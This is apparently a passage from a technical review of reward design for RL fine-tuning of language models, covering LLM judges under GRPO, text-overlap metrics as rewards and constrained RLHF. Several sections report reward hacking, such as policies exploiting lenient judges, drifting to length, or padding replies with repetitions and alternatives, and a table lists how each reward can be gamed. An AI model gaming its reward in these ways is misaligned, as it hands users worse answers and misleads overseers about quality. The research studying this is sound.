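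The title is harder to defend for the smaller policies. On the mixed tasks, only Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 26B improved the 1.7B policy compared with no training. Qwen3 235B left it unchanged, and the other seven judges with completed runs made it worse. The 4B policy shows the same pattern, with the same three judges helping. Two of the three are cheap open models, so a developer can still save money, but only by picking the right one. On the hard tasks alone, most judges improved policies of every size.

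Some runs collapsed, including one with LFM2 24B as the judge, in which the 1.7B policy's average answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. The agreement test would have ruled out LFM2 24B, whose verdicts were barely better than chance. But Qwen3 8B would have passed, since it agreed with the references as often as Gemma 4 26B did, and policies of all three sizes trained with it ended far below their starting scores. The team does not know why. In the initial screening, Qwen3 8B had failed to return a verdict on 8.2% of criteria, a problem most of the other judges did not have, but this has not been shown to have caused the collapse.

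How well a judge's accuracy predicts scores therefore depends on whether the collapsed runs are included. Without the Qwen3 8B judge, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of judge, while how consistently a judge repeated its own verdicts predicted almost nothing. With that judge included, no measure accounted for more than about 10% for the 8B policy. Most combinations of judge and policy had only one usable run, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

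### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Since GRPO ignores anything that shifts all the rewards in a group equally, some of a judge's mistakes matter less than an agreement test suggests. Suppose eight responses to a medical question all omit a required warning and are otherwise equally good. Judge A credits all eight with the warning. Judge B credits only the longest. Judge A has made eight mistakes and Judge B one, so Judge B looks far better in an agreement test. But Judge A's rewards are all equal and leave the policy unchanged, while Judge B gives the longest response an advantage of +2.65 and teaches the policy to write more. (Judge A does have a cost, because it would not reward a response that included the warning.)

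The same reasoning applies to the biases above. All the responses in a group come from one policy, so a judge's general preference for that model family raises all their scores together and mostly cancels. A preference for longer responses does not cancel, because the responses differ in length. Random errors do not cancel within a group either, but their direction varies between groups, so they tend to average out over many training steps. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work, by three of the same researchers, in which random errors in up to 20% of the rewards for programming tasks lowered performance by only about one point.

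Tied rewards remove information but don't distort it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, six of eight responses get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. Of the 28 possible pairs (8 × 7/2), 15 or 53.6% are tied (6 × 5/2).

The mean reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation is about 0.263. The six tied responses each get an advantage of +0.47, the seventh gets −0.28 and the eighth gets −2.56. The policy mostly learns to avoid whatever went wrong in the eighth response. If one of the six tied responses is much better than the other five, training can't favour it.

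Ordinary agreement figures can hide a judge's weakness at comparing responses to the same prompt, because they pool responses to different prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation arose because both sets of scores tended to be lower on the same prompts, which does not help in choosing between responses to a single prompt.

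Picking the response that GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21% of the gain that perfect selection would bring over a random pick. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied. Recalibrating five judges' scores without changing the order of the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but did not improve the selections.

Comparing responses directly recovered much of the lost information. On matched pairs, it cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the gain captured from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test, which used four responses and counted all tokens, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately. Landesberg did not train any policies, but GRPO depends on the same differences between responses to one prompt.

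### Ratings, batches and ties

Besides the placement of critiques, Zhang and colleagues varied two features of the judging format across the same 16 combinations of policy, judge and test set. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B. The first feature was whether the judge marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10.

Ratings produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and training on them gave the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, ratings gave the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings. The accuracy figures are not perfectly comparable, because a rating that is slightly off earns partial credit.

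Putting all criteria into one call won only six of the 16 comparisons. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria that were not near the end of the list. For the Qwen3-1.7B policy on science questions, the share of pairs that the smaller judge scored as ties rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the share of groups in which all eight rewards were equal rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. A third of the groups therefore gave the policy no training signal, yet its scores fell by only about one point on one science test and two on the other.

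Another result suggests that ties often waste computation without making the trained model worse. When GPT-OSS-20B judged answers to medical questions without writing a critique, ties for the same policy rose from 34.8% to 69.4%. The policy scored 0.262 on HealthBench, compared with 0.261 when the judge wrote a critique first. The groups whose verdicts still differed were apparently enough to train it. Most gaps between formats were about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and with a seven-billion-parameter policy, batching did better in two of four comparisons.

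### Confidence and disagreement between judges

Combining judges that have different weaknesses might produce a better reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Judging the Judges*. (This Liu is not the one who led the Meta and Yale study.) They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on medical questions separately with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. The untrained policy scored 0.257 on HealthBench, and the trained policies scored between 0.296, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, and 0.339, with GPT-4o-mini.

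Averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 did not help. It produced a score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 produced with each judge alone. The team then added a filter. When the two ratings of a response differed by more than 30% of the scale, the response received the average reward of the rest of its group, which made its advantage zero. The filter removed about 5% of responses and raised the score to 0.347.

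The second addition uses the judge's confidence. A judge that gives ratings from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each digit before it writes one. From these probabilities, the team computed an expected rating E and a variance, and set the judge's weight at

c = 1/(1 + variance)

The reward is the weighted average of the judges' expected ratings, divided by 5. If one judge is certain of a 4, its expected rating E is 4 and its weight c is 1. If the other is split evenly between 2 and 4, its E is 3, its variance is 1 and its c is 0.5. The weighted average is then (4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5, or about 3.67, and the reward is 0.73. A plain average would give 0.70. The expected ratings differ by a quarter of the scale, so the filter would keep this response.

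With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, confidence weighting alone scored 0.330, lower than either judge by itself. Adding the filter raised the score to 0.364, the best result in the study. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406. The difference was not statistically significant over five runs.

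In tests with Gemini and DeepSeek on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the score was 0.314 without the filter and 0.330 with the filter's threshold at 30%. Raising the threshold to 35%, which removed only 2% of responses, lowered the score to 0.273. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause of this drop than the removal of so few responses, and it could also explain part of the filter's apparent benefit.

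In the team's logs of later runs, which paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the filter removed about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. In one case, the rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. With this pair, the filter mainly withholds credit that the more lenient judge would have given. It would not catch errors that both judges make, like those that let wrong answers past whole panels in Zhou's experiments.

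### Why weak judges fail in some experiments and not in others

GPT-4o-mini trained the best policy of any single judge in the Berkeley study, but in the Scale AI study it was the weak judge that the policy learned to exploit. One difference is that the Berkeley team also used GPT-4o-mini to grade the finished policies, which gave an advantage to a policy that had learned to score well with it. When the team regraded the same answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, the GPT-4o-mini policy fell from 33.9% to 30.8%, while the DeepSeek policy fell only from 33.8% to 33.2%. The two-judge combination still scored highest, at 35.5%.

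The evaluation's length limit also affected the scores. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.322 when its answers could run to 8,192 tokens. On the 1,000-prompt sample, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 0.208, below the untrained policy's 0.266, because 97% of its answers hit the limit.

The judges' error rates also differ more than their headline figures do, because those figures come from tests of unequal difficulty. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the references of Plesner and colleagues on 82% to 83% of HealthBench criteria, and with the Scale AI panel on 92.1% of medical criteria. Gemma 4 26B scored 78% to 79% on the first test, three to five points behind GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini's 82.9% on the second test's medical criteria was higher than Gemma's score but nine points behind GPT-OSS-120B, and in science it was 16 points behind.

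On HealthBench, Gemma's share of wrong "met" verdicts (26% to 33%) was also higher than GPT-OSS-120B's (20% to 25%), by a factor of about 1.3. In the Scale AI medical test, GPT-4o-mini's share was twice that of GPT-OSS-120B. Plesner and colleagues did not include GPT-4o-mini among their twelve judges, so their good results with cheap judges do not extend to a judge with that model's error rate.

The studies also differ in training length. With the weak judge, the Scale AI policy's HealthBench score rose until step 200 and then fell. Plesner and colleagues evaluated their policies after about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench, and the Berkeley runs also lasted 100 steps. Step counts are not directly comparable, because the studies used different settings and only Scale AI applied a KL penalty. Still, a policy that will later exploit its judge may show no drop in score by step 100.

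Plesner and colleagues' reference judges graded the policies with the same kind of rubric that had supplied the reward. In the Scale AI study, a panel preferred the trained policy when it used the rubric, but its preference reversed when it judged without the rubric. Plesner and colleagues did not compare the policies without rubrics or test specifically for reward hacking. Their results support using a good cheap judge for a short run when the aim is a higher rubric score, but they don't show whether readers would prefer the answers.

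## Text-overlap metrics and judges, each as the only reward

Some teams have trained chat models with a fixed metric as the only reward. In May 2025, one team reported that BLEU worked almost as well as a reward model. A month later, another team, which shared one member with the first, found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore hardly helped. The teams started from different models and used different reference answers, which may help explain the different results. Using only a judge is not always better. In a third experiment, a model trained with only a judge as reward wrote replies that human raters never preferred to the real ones.

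### How BLEU scores a response

If p_1 to p_4 are the shares of the response's single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four that also occur in the reference, the BLEU score is

BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the response is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the response.

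Suppose the reference is "the library stays open until nine on Fridays" and the response is "the library stays open until six on Fridays". The reference contains seven of the response's eight words, five of its seven pairs, three of its six triples and two of its five sequences of four. The product of these shares is 0.125, and its fourth root is about 0.59. The response "on Fridays it closes at nine" is correct, but it scores zero because it shares three words and one pair with the reference but no triples.

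Two rules prevent the simplest ways of gaming the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a word or sequence counts as a match only as often as it occurs in a reference, so "the the the the" gets one match out of four if the reference contains "the" once. The brevity penalty lowers the scores of very short responses. "The library stays open" matches perfectly, but because it is half the reference's length, its score falls to exp(−1), or 0.37.

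The same guide advises against BLEU for open-ended answers with a single reference, because even good answers often score near zero. Low scores matter less under GRPO, as long as the better response scores slightly higher.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU's choices with human preferences on about 900 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. BLEU, using five references written by strong models, chose the response people preferred in 74.2% of pairs. Always choosing the longer response matched people's preferences in 65.1%. A 27-billion-parameter reward model matched them in either 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper gives both figures). BLEU did worst on mathematics, where two correct solutions can share few symbols.

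### Training on BLEU alone

For training, Chang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from a public dataset that includes an answer to each. They had the untrained model respond to all of them, scored the responses with BLEU, and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores.

The choice of training prompts strongly affected the results. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, the policy's average benchmark score rose from 34.3 before training to 45.3 with the hardest prompts and 40.7 with random ones, but fell to 33.4 with the easiest. A low BLEU score may often mean that the untrained model didn't answer the prompt at all. For example, when asked for headlines about bio-energy, untrained Qwen2.5-7B wrote a programming exercise about baskets of fruit.

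The main experiment used GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The table shows averages over four chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. "Imitation" is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the reference answers word by word.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
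| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward came within 2.4 points of training with the reward model on both Qwen models and slightly beat it on Llama, which had already gone through a round of imitation. Random rewards brought no real gain, so the improvement came from BLEU, not just from running GRPO. But imitation with the same references and number of steps did better than BLEU on both Qwen models, and it doesn't need rollouts. The experiment is good evidence that BLEU can replace a reward model, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning with BLEU is worth doing.

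Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU policy and the reward-model policy, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second rater preferred the reward-model policy's answer in the other 47.5%. The raters agreed only moderately with each other. Their judgements are consistent with the benchmarks but would not reveal a small difference in quality.

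There was little sign of gaming. The BLEU-trained 7B policy began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so the habit can't have come directly from BLEU. The BLEU policy scored higher than the reward-model policy on two sets of questions, and about the same on a third, when an automatic fact-checker compared the answers with web searches.

### Why the references matter

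A policy trained on BLEU learns to write like the reference responses, so their quality limits what it can learn. In the Chatbot Arena test, BLEU's agreement with people was above 72% with single references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. It fell to 60.9% with references from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is worse than always choosing the longer response.

In training, the length of the references mattered at least as much as the strength of the model that wrote them. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 hard prompts, with references from several sources. The dataset's own answers, almost half of them written by people, gave the best average score, 45.3. References from Claude gave 42.4 and those from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B gave 41.9. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first on Chatbot Arena at the time, gave 34.6, almost exactly the score before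 training.

Gemini's answers averaged about 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512 during training. Against a 670-token reference, the brevity penalty multiplies the score of a 300-token response by 0.29 and that of a 512-token response by 0.73. The reward would depend heavily on length, regardless of content. Chang and colleagues add that long texts contain so many unmatched sequences that they obscure the useful matches.

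Good references don't have to be expensive. Generating answers to all 50,000 prompts cost $237 with Claude and $23 with DeepSeek-V3. For ordinary chat, people therefore probably don't have to write the references, though the policy then depends on a stronger model having answered well.

### ROUGE-L, BERTScore and two trained scorers

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares four rewards under the same GRPO recipe. The first two are BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The third is PrefBERT, a model of 150 million parameters that the team trained on 19,000 examples, each with a reference, a response and a quality rating from 1 to 5. The fourth is a conventional reward model of three billion parameters, which takes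 the prompt and the response as input but no reference.

During training, the ROUGE-L reward rose by only about 0.05 and the BERTScore reward by 0.25. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and by its ratings, training on either metric made the 3B policy slightly worse. The average rating was 3.59 before training, 3.37 after training with ROUGE-L and 3.49 with BERTScore, compared with 3.98 with PrefBERT and 3.99 with the reward model.

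Li and colleagues suggest that the flat curves reflect a signal too weak to learn from. But under GRPO, a small gap in reward can count as much as a large one. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft of the work by Liang, Li and colleagues, gives an example of this, with a prompt that asked for 66 words in support of a petition to save a television series.

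| Scorer | 688-word response | 58-word response |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Reward model | 0.37 | 0.22 |

If these two responses formed a group, the better-scored one would get an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. ROUGE-L would therefore give the same advantages as PrefBERT, and BERTScore would give the opposite ones. But a few words of chance overlap could reverse a gap of 0.02.

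The reward model scored the 688-word response higher, and the policy trained with this reward learned to write at length. By step 60, its responses were reaching the 1,024-token limit. Its final answers averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for the PrefBERT policy and about 180 for the policies trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The references averaged 185 words, so those two metrics at least kept answers close to the reference length.

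Four of the researchers then rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The reward-model policy, which GPT-4 had placed first among the trained policies, averaged 2.55, well below the untrained model's 3.21. PrefBERT averaged 3.36, ROUGE-L 3.31 and BERTScore 3.23. The small gaps between these three deserve little weight, partly because PrefBERT's overall average is lower than its average on each of the three datasets, which should be impossible. PrefBERT has a clearer lead in the share of answers rated 4 or 5, with 51% against about 42% for both ROUGE-L and BERTScore and 38% for the untrained model.

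The ratings may also reward polish. In one example that the team presents as a success, the PrefBERT policy calls a man the founder of a furniture company, but the reference calls him a film actor. The analysis praises the answer's depth and narrative structure and doesn't mention the contradiction.

BLEU probably succeeded where ROUGE-L and BERTScore failed mainly because the policies trained with it started out weaker. The formulas probably matter less, since Chang and colleagues also got good results with BERTScore. Their policies had little or no training as assistants, so moving closer to a competent answer was an improvement. Li and colleagues started from models that Alibaba had already turned into assistants. Their references included casual Reddit replies and answers from an old OpenAI model, and imitating them directly lowered the human rating to 1.93. When a policy already writes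 better than its references, raising its overlap score can make its answers worse.

### Metrics and a judge in the same experiment

Strictly speaking, neither study trained a policy on a judge. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared metrics with judges directly in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They first trained two models to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers. Each model then wrote five responses to every prompt, and a scorer picked the best and worst. Finally, they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a reward during training, to make the best response more likely relative to the worst.

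The judge was the model itself after the imitation stage. The table shows results on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks use a language model to compare answers, and AlpacaEval corrects for the answers' length.

| Scorer | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
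| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Both metrics improved both models, so overlap with a good reference carries useful information even after imitation training. The judges improved the models more, and the judge that saw the reference improved them most. However, language models also graded these results, and they may favor the same kinds of response as the training judge. DPO also used responses generated before this stage of training, so the policies could not adapt to the judge step by step, as they do under GRPO.

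### A judge that rewarded the wrong replies

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A copy of the same model served as the judge. It compared each predicted reply with the real one and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information.

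The researchers had tried three judges on 50 samples labelled by people. They report results only for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5. Its scores correlated with the human labels at more than 0.5 for similarity and completeness, but at only about 0.35 for style and intention, so the team dropped those two criteria. Claude was too expensive for training. The team chose Qwen instead because its scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5 on 100 samples.

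That chain is weaker than it looks. If a and b are the correlations of two judges' scores along such a chain, the correlation between its ends can be as low as

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a and b both at 0.5, this is 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5. Qwen probably did better than that, but agreement with Claude at this level doesn't guarantee any agreement with people.

During training, the judge's score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the policy could reason before replying. Meanwhile, the average log-probability the policy assigned to the real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with it. If these are averages per token, as is usual, the typical probability of each token in the real reply fell from about 2.8% to 1.2% without reasoning and 0.004% with it.

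A good reply can differ from the one a person gave, so a falling likelihood alone would not prove that the replies were bad. Two people therefore compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones. The untrained model had a win rate of 36.5%, while neither judge-trained policy won any comparisons.

The policies had learned to write long monologues, repeat earlier lines, confirm details that nobody had questioned, ask needless questions and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks, but the policies learned others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but the team never trained a policy against it.

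### Rewarding the likelihood of the real reply

Gandhi and colleagues' alternative needs no judge. The policy reads the conversation x and writes some reasoning z, and the reward is the log-probability that it then assigns to the real reply y. The training objective is

L = average over z of log p(y | x, z)

Training on it makes the real reply more likely after the reasoning, as imitation would, and also makes useful reasoning more common. As in GRPO, the policy writes 16 pieces of reasoning for each conversation, and those that make the real reply more likely than average get a positive advantage.

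The objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the real reply's average probability over all possible reasoning. Suppose two lines of reasoning are equally common, and the real reply has a probability of 0.4 under one and 0.1 under the other. The average probability is 0.25, whose logarithm is −1.39, while the average of the two logarithms is −1.61. The objective is the second figure, and raising it raises the lowest value the first can take.

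The average log-probability rose to −1.24, compared with −1.72 for plain imitation. This gain is expected, since the method trains for exactly this number. In the human comparison, the method scored 49.75%, about what a perfect imitation of people would score, and plain imitation scored 47.25%. With two raters and 100 samples, that difference could easily be chance. The evidence that both methods beat this judge is much stronger than the evidence that reasoning helps.

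The benefit of reasoning disappeared on mathematical proofs. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), policies trained on proofs with log-probability rewards soon wrote almost no reasoning and ended up performing about the same as policies trained by imitation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, show that a judge can work for this kind of task. (This Wang is not the one who studied judge hacking on school mathematics.) Their judge, a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, saw a user's earlier messages, the real reply and the policy's reply, and rated from 1 to 7 which reply was more likely to be the real one. With s as the rating, the reward was

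r = (min(s, 5) − 1)/6

so a reply gained nothing from a rating above 5. The team had seen policies in early runs earn ratings that made them seem more human than the actual person, and took this as a sign of gaming. It also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real one.

In chat, human raters mistook the Turing-reward policy's reply for the real one in 57% of comparisons. A policy trained with a similarity judge reached 50%, as did the Turing-reward policy on Reddit discussions. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the 57% is slightly suspicious and may mean that the policy exaggerates the traits people associate with human writing.

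Wang and colleagues also tried the log-probability reward, which did worse than both judges when Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated the results. But this doesn't refute the full method, because they left out the part of the objective that directly makes the real reply more likely. They did so because training was more stable without it. Their results do show that using a judge doesn't have to fail as it did for Gandhi and colleagues, though the larger model, the cap and the length penalty could each explain the difference.

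### How each reward can be gamed

| Reward | Reference answer it needs | How a policy can game it |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE-L | a good answer of a length the policy can reach | reusing the reference's typical phrases, even around a false fact |
| BERTScore | a good answer, with less need for matching words | writing generic text on the right topic |
| PrefBERT | a good answer, plus human ratings to train the scorer | polished style and formatting |
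| Conventional reward model | none, but preference pairs to train it | length |
| Judge of similarity to a real reply | the reply a person actually gave | covering many possibilities in one reply |
| Likelihood of a real reply | the reply a person actually gave | little scope, since the policy's own reply earns nothing |

Some of these weaknesses follow from the scoring rules but did not appear in the experiments. For example, Chang and colleagues found no policy that raised its BLEU score by writing false or empty text.

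The policy gamed the similarity judge even though the judge had a reference for every reply, so a reference alone does not prevent gaming. Whether the reward penalises additions also matters. A completeness score rises when a reply covers more of the reference, and adding five alternatives makes it more likely that one will match. BLEU divides the matches by everything in the response, so if only one of the five matched, the other four would lower the score. But BLEU also penalises a good point that the reference leaves out.

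The likelihood reward is the hardest to game but also the narrowest. It suits predicting what a person will say, where the real reply is the target by definition. For an assistant, it would train the policy to reproduce the recorded answer, including its mistakes.

References can also make a judge more accurate if its instructions explain how to use them. Shi and colleagues tested 11 judges on pairs of responses that people had labelled. Accuracy averaged 73.7% with their best instructions for judging without a reference, and 79.1% when the judges saw an answer from GPT-4o and had to check each response against it. It averaged only 74.0% with an existing prompt that supplied the same answer but gave little guidance on how to use it.

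Reference quality still mattered in training. When Shi and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3's answers with those of the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the Llama model's final AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1 to 44.4, while its Arena-Hard score barely changed. Most of the AlpacaEval drop was already present after imitation, before the judge had scored anything.

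## A dialogue model rewarded for word overlap and intent

When a reward adds several scores, each score can stop tracking quality at a different point in training. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024, first posted October 2023). They trained a small dialogue model on a mix of METEOR, a word-overlap score, and a check of each reply's intent, and looked for the value of each score beyond which replies got worse. They then used these values as targets and replaced the fixed weights with weights that rise while a score is below its target and fall, even below zero, once it is above. This beat a fixed sum by the team's own measure, but no person rated the replies, and finding the targets took ten training runs.

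### The conversations and the reward

The setup comes from Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), who tested reinforcement learning on seven language tasks in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. One task used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 everyday English conversations. According to *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation* (2023), the conversations came from websites, and people rewrote them and labelled them with intentions and emotions. The policy was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It read up to five utterances and wrote the next one.

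The reward compared this reply with the one in the dataset:

R = 0.25 × METEOR + 0.75 × intent match

A second small model, RoBERTa, classified replies by intent, such as giving information, asking a question or making a request. The intent match was 1 if the policy's reply had the same intent as the real reply and 0 otherwise. A reply with the right intent and a METEOR score of 0.20 therefore received a reward of 0.80, while one with the wrong intent and a METEOR score of 0.40 received 0.10. Since METEOR cannot exceed 1, no reply with the wrong intent could score higher than one with the right intent.

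Neither part of the reward is a language-model judge, and the intent classifier only labels a reply's category without assessing the reply. But as with a judge, a policy can score well on it with a poor reply, since any question counts as a match when the real reply was a question. Anyone who combines a judge's score with a fixed metric also faces the same choices as here, namely how much weight to give each and how far to optimize the combined reward.

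Ramamurthy and colleagues had people rate 100 replies from each model, with three raters per reply. Training with PPO raised average coherence from 3.84 to 4.18 out of 5. Average quality rose only from 3.20 to 3.32, which could easily be chance. A model trained only to imitate the dataset's replies scored 3.59 for quality. The team listed dialogue among the tasks where the reward was not easy to hack.

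### Finding where each score stops helping

Moskovitz and colleagues used the same conversations, the same model and the same two scores. To see over-optimisation they needed a separate measure of quality, and they built one from six automatic metrics. Three measured overlap with the real reply (two versions of BLEU, and ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs). The other three measured the variety and length of the text. The team rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and computed

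evaluation score = ½ × (average of the overlap metrics + average of the variety and length metrics)

The researchers chose these metrics so that the score would rise and then fall as METEOR or intent increased, and they say they did not try to model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows what a developer might do about over-optimisation where it occurs, but can't show how common it is in dialogue.

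The team first trained policies on METEOR alone and on intent alone, with no KL penalty and five repeats of each. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell, as in OpenAI's experiments with a single reward model. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "proxy point" for the value of a reward at which the evaluation score starts to fall.

A proxy point from a run with one reward may be wrong for a run with two. The team plotted the evaluation score from all ten runs against both METEOR and intent and fitted a smooth surface to the points, ignoring regions with little data. The surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, meaning 48% of replies had the right intent. These values differed from the proxy points of the separate runs. The peak was a prediction, since no single run had reached that combination.

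Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the two scores, and a simplified example shows how this can happen. Let m and t be the gains in METEOR and intent since the start of training, in arbitrary units, and suppose that

quality = 10 − (m − 3)² − (t − 3)²

Quality is then highest when both gains are 3. If a developer trains on METEOR alone and intent doesn't change, quality peaks at m = 3. If each unit of METEOR also raises intent by half a unit, quality peaks at m = 3.6, because up to that point the improvement in intent outweighs the harm from too much METEOR. If each unit of METEOR lowers intent by half a unit, quality peaks at m = 1.2. The best METEOR gain is 3 in all three cases, but when a developer trains on METEOR alone, quality peaks there only if intent doesn't change.

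The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the abstract suggests. The team studied only one pair of scores and never varied the correlation between them. Even without any correlation, the peaks would also move if the best level of METEOR depended on the level of intent. Either way, the practical advice for developers is to search for the targets jointly.

### Replacing the fixed sum with targets

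A sum with fixed weights keeps rewarding higher METEOR scores after they have stopped helping. Stopping the run early doesn't solve this, because one score may pass its peak while the other is still far below its own. The best weights also depend on how long the run lasts.

Moskovitz and colleagues turned the scores into constraints. In their most successful version, the policy has to stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while averaging 0.23 on METEOR and 0.48 on intent. The policy would not change at all without these targets, so it moves only as far as they require.

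The standard way to solve such a problem is to fold the conditions into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L = −KL + μ_M × (METEOR − 0.23) + μ_I × (intent − 0.48)

KL is the divergence from the original model, and METEOR and intent are averages over the policy's replies. The numbers μ_M and μ_I are Lagrange multipliers, which act as the weights of the two scores. Training adjusts the policy to make L larger and the multipliers to make L smaller. If METEOR is below 0.23, its bracket is negative, so a larger μ_M makes L smaller. If METEOR is above 0.23, a smaller μ_M does. This gives the update

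new μ = old μ + η × (target − current average)

where η sets the size of the step. Multipliers can grow very large when the averages are noisy, so the team passed each one through the function tanh, which keeps the weight between −1 and 1.

Suppose η is 5 and μ_M is 0.20, which makes METEOR's weight tanh(0.20), or about 0.20. The latest replies average 0.19 on METEOR, which is 0.04 too low. The multiplier rises to 0.20 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.40, and the weight rises to 0.38. A reply that scores 0.30 on METEOR now earns 0.038 more than one that scores 0.20.

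Later in the run μ_M has fallen to 0.04, and the average METEOR score has reached 0.25, which is 0.02 too high. The new multiplier is 0.04 + 5 × (−0.02) = −0.06, and the weight is also about −0.06. The reply that scores 0.30 now earns 0.006 less than the one that scores 0.20. Training pushes METEOR down until the average is back at its target. (The values of η and μ are invented. In the team's software the slope of tanh also scales each step, which would shrink these two by less than 4%.)

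Negative weights are possible only because the condition requires METEOR to equal exactly 0.23. If it required at least 0.23, the lowest useful weight would be zero, and METEOR could keep rising as a side effect of training on intent.

Since 2019, many developers had used a rule to adjust the weight on the KL penalty, raising it when the policy had drifted further than intended and lowering it when the policy had drifted less. Moskovitz and colleagues extended the idea to the reward weights.

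### Results against ordinary PPO

The team compared five methods. All of them used PPO to update the policy and differed only in what they asked of it.

| Method | What the policy maximises | Condition on METEOR and intent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | fixed weighted sum, with a limit on KL | none | below the two best |
| PPO-SAT | closeness of each reply's scores to the targets | none | below the two best |
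| μ-PPO | closeness to the original model | at least the target | second best, with intent drifting above its target |
| All-PPO | fixed weighted sum, with a limit on KL | at most the target | below the two best, with unstable weights |
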